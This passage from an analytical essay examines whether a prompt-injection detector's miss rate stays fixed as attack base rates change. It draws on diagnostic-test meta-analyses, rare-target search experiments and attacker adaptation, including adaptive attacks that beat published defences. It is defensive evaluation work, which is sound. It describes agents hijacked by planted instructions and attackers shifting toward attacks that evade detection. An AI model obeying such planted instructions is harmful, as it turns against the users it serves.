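Shifts as large as those in the main analysis would matter little for deployed risk compared with the uncertainty about attack rates. If the odds of catching an attack rose by 47%, the detector in the running example would miss 61 attacks in 100 instead of 69. An operator's guess at the base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the medical results may not apply at a base rate as low as the 0.1% in the running example, since half of the meta-analyses had a median prevalence between about 12% and 41%.

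Not every test shows the pattern. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile* pools studies of a genetic test for a gut infection. Sensitivity was 99% in studies with a prevalence below 15% and 97% in the others, and specificity was 96% and 95%, respectively. A test for a bacterial gene probably has fewer borderline cases than a test that measures a gradual trait, although the studies varied a good deal.

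### Why the correlations do not settle the cause

Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is often a proxy for how ill the patients are, and do not claim that prevalence itself changes a test's error rates. They list other possible reasons why error rates vary with prevalence, such as different cut-offs and mistakes in the reference test that researchers use to decide who is ill. They could not separate these explanations because only 14 of the 92 reviews behind their data discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

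A flawed reference test can create this pattern by itself. Suppose a new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% in every population. The reference test detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly calls 5% of healthy ones sick, and the two tests err independently. In 1,000 patients with a true prevalence of 10%, the reference test labels 125 people as sick, but 45 of them are healthy. The new test correctly clears most of those 45, and the researchers count each of these correct results as a miss.

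| True prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 81% | 73% |

Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated this and other faults, with 10,000 studies of 500 patients for each scenario. With a perfect reference test, the correlation between estimated prevalence and estimated sensitivity was −0.03. With imperfect reference tests, it was about 0.86, and the correlation between estimated prevalence and estimated specificity was between −0.94 and −0.98. Murad and colleagues found associations in the same directions in real studies.

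Mislabelled data would distort an audit of a prompt injection detector even more, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks and flags 1% of benign documents, and reviewers label all 100,000 documents from one day but mistake 1 benign document in 1,000 for an attack. If the day has 100 real attacks, the reviewers will also label about 100 benign documents as attacks, and the detector will correctly pass nearly all of them. Its miss rate will then appear to be about 50%, compared with about 10% on a day with 1,000 real attacks. An operator who compared the two days might conclude that the detector works better when attacks are common, although its true miss rate was 1% on both.

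Lu and colleagues also found that a spectrum effect alone produced no correlation when the reference test was perfect and the feature that made some patients harder to diagnose varied between studies independently of prevalence. The *H. pylori* study by Lunet and colleagues is a real example, with sensitivity differing by 30 points between two groups with almost equal prevalence. When the simulated feature affected both the risk of disease and the accuracy of the test, a correlation of −0.6 between sensitivity and prevalence appeared even with a perfect reference test. In the models of Brenner and Gefeller and of Usher-Smith and colleagues, one underlying trait determines both prevalence and the number of borderline cases, so their results don't contradict the simulation.

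Lu and colleagues conclude that any such association is between estimates, not between the true quantities. That conclusion is too strong for an operator, because the detector in the hostile stream above actually misses a smaller share of attacks, without any mislabelling. The share changes because the mix of texts has changed, so reporting each kind of text separately would remove the change. Lu and colleagues recommend the equivalent for medicine, reporting results for each subgroup.

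### Whether the class produces the features

Computer scientists had a similar argument in 2005. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance Under Varying Class Distributions*, Webb and Ting warned against using one dataset's ROC curve to predict how a classifier will perform when the proportions of the classes change. They wrote that the prediction can fail when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the class causally depends on the features the classifier uses.

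Fawcett and Flach replied in the same issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that these concerns apply mainly to one of two kinds of problem. In the kind they thought safe, the class produces the features, as when an infection causes a fever. More infections then mean more fevers, but the share of infected people who have a fever can stay the same. In the other kind, the features produce the class, as when smoking raises the risk of heart disease. If heart disease becomes more common because more people smoke, the new patients differ from earlier ones in a feature the classifier uses, so its sensitivity can change. The chance of disease for a person with given features stays stable in this case.

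A detector's error rates on planted instructions may stay fixed when attacks become more common, because an attacker decides to attack before writing the text, and attacking more often need not change what the text says. If an attacker sends ten times as many copies of one instruction in similar documents, the detector should miss about the same share of them.

Error rates can change with the base rate if the label depends on whether the attack worked. In the AgentDojo sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used, a session with an injection counts as hijacked only if the attacker's goal was reached, which depends on both the injection's wording and the agent. If an operator switched to an agent that resists most injections, fewer sessions would be hijacked, and those would come from the injections that still worked. The detector might miss a larger or smaller share of these sessions than before,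 so its miss rate could change along with the base rate even if attackers sent exactly the same texts.

Webb and Ting's point about subclasses is harder to avoid. It applies even when the class produces the features, and miss rates differ widely between subclasses of attacks, from 1% to 69% for the larger Meta model.

### A surge of easy attacks

Suppose the assistant in the running example normally receives 100 planted hijacks a day among 100,000 documents. Then a criminal group starts a mass mailing that adds 900 planted scams a day, while the total number of documents stays the same. The larger Meta model misses 69.3% of hijacks and 21.7% of scams both before and during the mailing.

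| | Ordinary day | During the mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Missed hijacks | 69 | 69 |
| Missed scams | 0 | 195 |
| Pooled miss rate | 0.693 | 0.265 |
| Deployed risk | 0.0007 | 0.0026 |

Attacks become ten times as common during the mailing, but missed attacks become less than four times as common because the new attacks are easier to detect. An operator who multiplied the new base rate by the old miss rate would expect 693 missed attacks, when the actual number is 265. It is more dangerous to measure the miss rate during the mailing and keep using it afterwards, because the operator would then expect 26 missed attacks on an ordinary day, when the actual number is 69.

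A surge of hard attacks raises the pooled miss rate instead. If the ordinary traffic contained 100 scams and the surge added 900 hijacks, the pooled miss rate would rise from 0.217 to 0.645, and missed attacks would increase about thirtyfold. So a higher base rate can occur with either a lower or a higher miss rate. In both examples, label shift holds within each attack type but fails for attacks as a whole.

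### Reviewers who rarely see an attack

Many operators send flagged documents to a person, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

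Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses came from people pressing "no" out of habit. But in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that the effect persisted in a harder search through simulated X-ray images of luggage, even when volunteers could correct their answers.

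The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, tested people who handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

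In the running example, attacks make up 0.2% of the flagged documents, which is rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. If m is the share of flagged attacks that the reviewer overlooks, then:

Miss rate of detector and reviewer together = FNR + (1 − FNR)·m

The detector and reviewer together would miss about 71 of the day's 100 attacks if m were 7%, and about 78 if m were 30%. These values of m come from searches through pictures, so they are only a rough guide to reading text. But m depends on the detector's precision, the share of flagged documents that are attacks, and precision depends on π. The combined miss rate can therefore change with the base rate even if the detector's own miss rate doesn't.

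A detector with fewer false alarms would save the reviewer time and make attacks less rare in the queue. Wolfe and colleagues also found in 2007 that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to say "yes" and do not lose the ability to tell targets from other objects. Brief practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better standard for saying "yes". An operator could run similar sessions for reviewers, using known injections.

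This reluctance lowers sensitivity and raises specificity when disease is rare, which fits the direction of Murad and colleagues' results. About 60% of the studies in their second analysis concerned imaging, examination of tissue or cells, or physical examination and symptoms, which usually involve a person's judgement. But readers' reluctance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern was consistent across types of test, including blood tests.

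### How attackers respond to a detector

Attackers can notice which of their attacks get through and change what they send, whereas diseases don't usually change in response to a new test. The simplest change is to send more of what works. Suppose attackers start with equal numbers of scams and hijacks, then divide each later round's attacks in proportion to the number of each type that the larger Meta model missed in the previous round.

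| Round | Hijacks among attacks | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.455 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.580 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.651 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.679 |

The pooled miss rate climbs towards 0.693, the rate for hijacks, although the detector and the available attacks haven't changed. Real attackers won't follow such a simple rule, since they also care about what an attack earns them. If hijacks earn little, scammers may accept a lower success rate and keep running scams.

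The number of attacks can rise or fall, because attackers whose messages keep failing may retry or give up. If all the scammers in the first round gave up, the base rate would halve and the pooled miss rate would rise from 0.455 to 0.693. Deployed risk would fall by only about a quarter, because the detector was already stopping most of the attackers who left.

Attackers can also develop new attacks, which changes the miss rate within an attack type. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. This is strong evidence that a miss rate measured on fixed attacks can be far lower than the miss rate against a determined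 attacker. It does not show how many real attackers make that effort or how quickly a deployed detector gets worse.

There is less evidence from deployed systems. Biswas cites work in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved. Pendlebury and colleagues similarly found that their Android malware classifiers performed worse the newer the test apps were relative to the training apps. Google's figures for malicious web injections show that the number of attacks can rise quickly, but Google published no miss rate with them. An operator who sees more successful attacks therefore can't tell from such figures whether attackers have become more numerous or more skilful.

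Adaptation also makes comparisons between detectors less reliable, because attackers have more reason to work around a widely used detector than an obscure one. If many buyers switch to the detector with the lower published miss rate, its advantage may shrink.

### How far "intrinsic" holds

A miss rate can reasonably count as a property of a detector if it refers to one attack type k, one threshold t and a stated period T, written FNR_k(t, T). The period matters because attackers change their methods and vendors retrain their detectors, as Anthropic did with its biology detector in August 2026. The threshold matters because the cost-minimising threshold depends on the base rate, and adjusting it changes the miss rate even under perfect label shift.

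Using narrower types makes it safer to assume that error rates stay fixed, but it also makes that assumption harder to test. The type "planted hijacks" includes both instructions to use emoji and instructions to encode the output, and attackers could shift from one to the other. But Biswas had only 150 hijacks across five such categories, so a separate miss rate for each category would have a wide margin of error. The surrounding documents matter too, since ProtectAI-v2 gave the same instructions much lower scores when they appeared inside coherent text.

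Rerunning an old test cannot show whether attackers have changed. If an operator scored Biswas's 60 planted scams every month with the same software and threshold, the miss rate would be 0.217 every time. To detect a change, the operator needs fresh attacks of the same type, collected independently of whether the detector flagged them. With 100 fresh scams a month, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the operator could notice a rise from 22% to 40% but not a rise to 25%.
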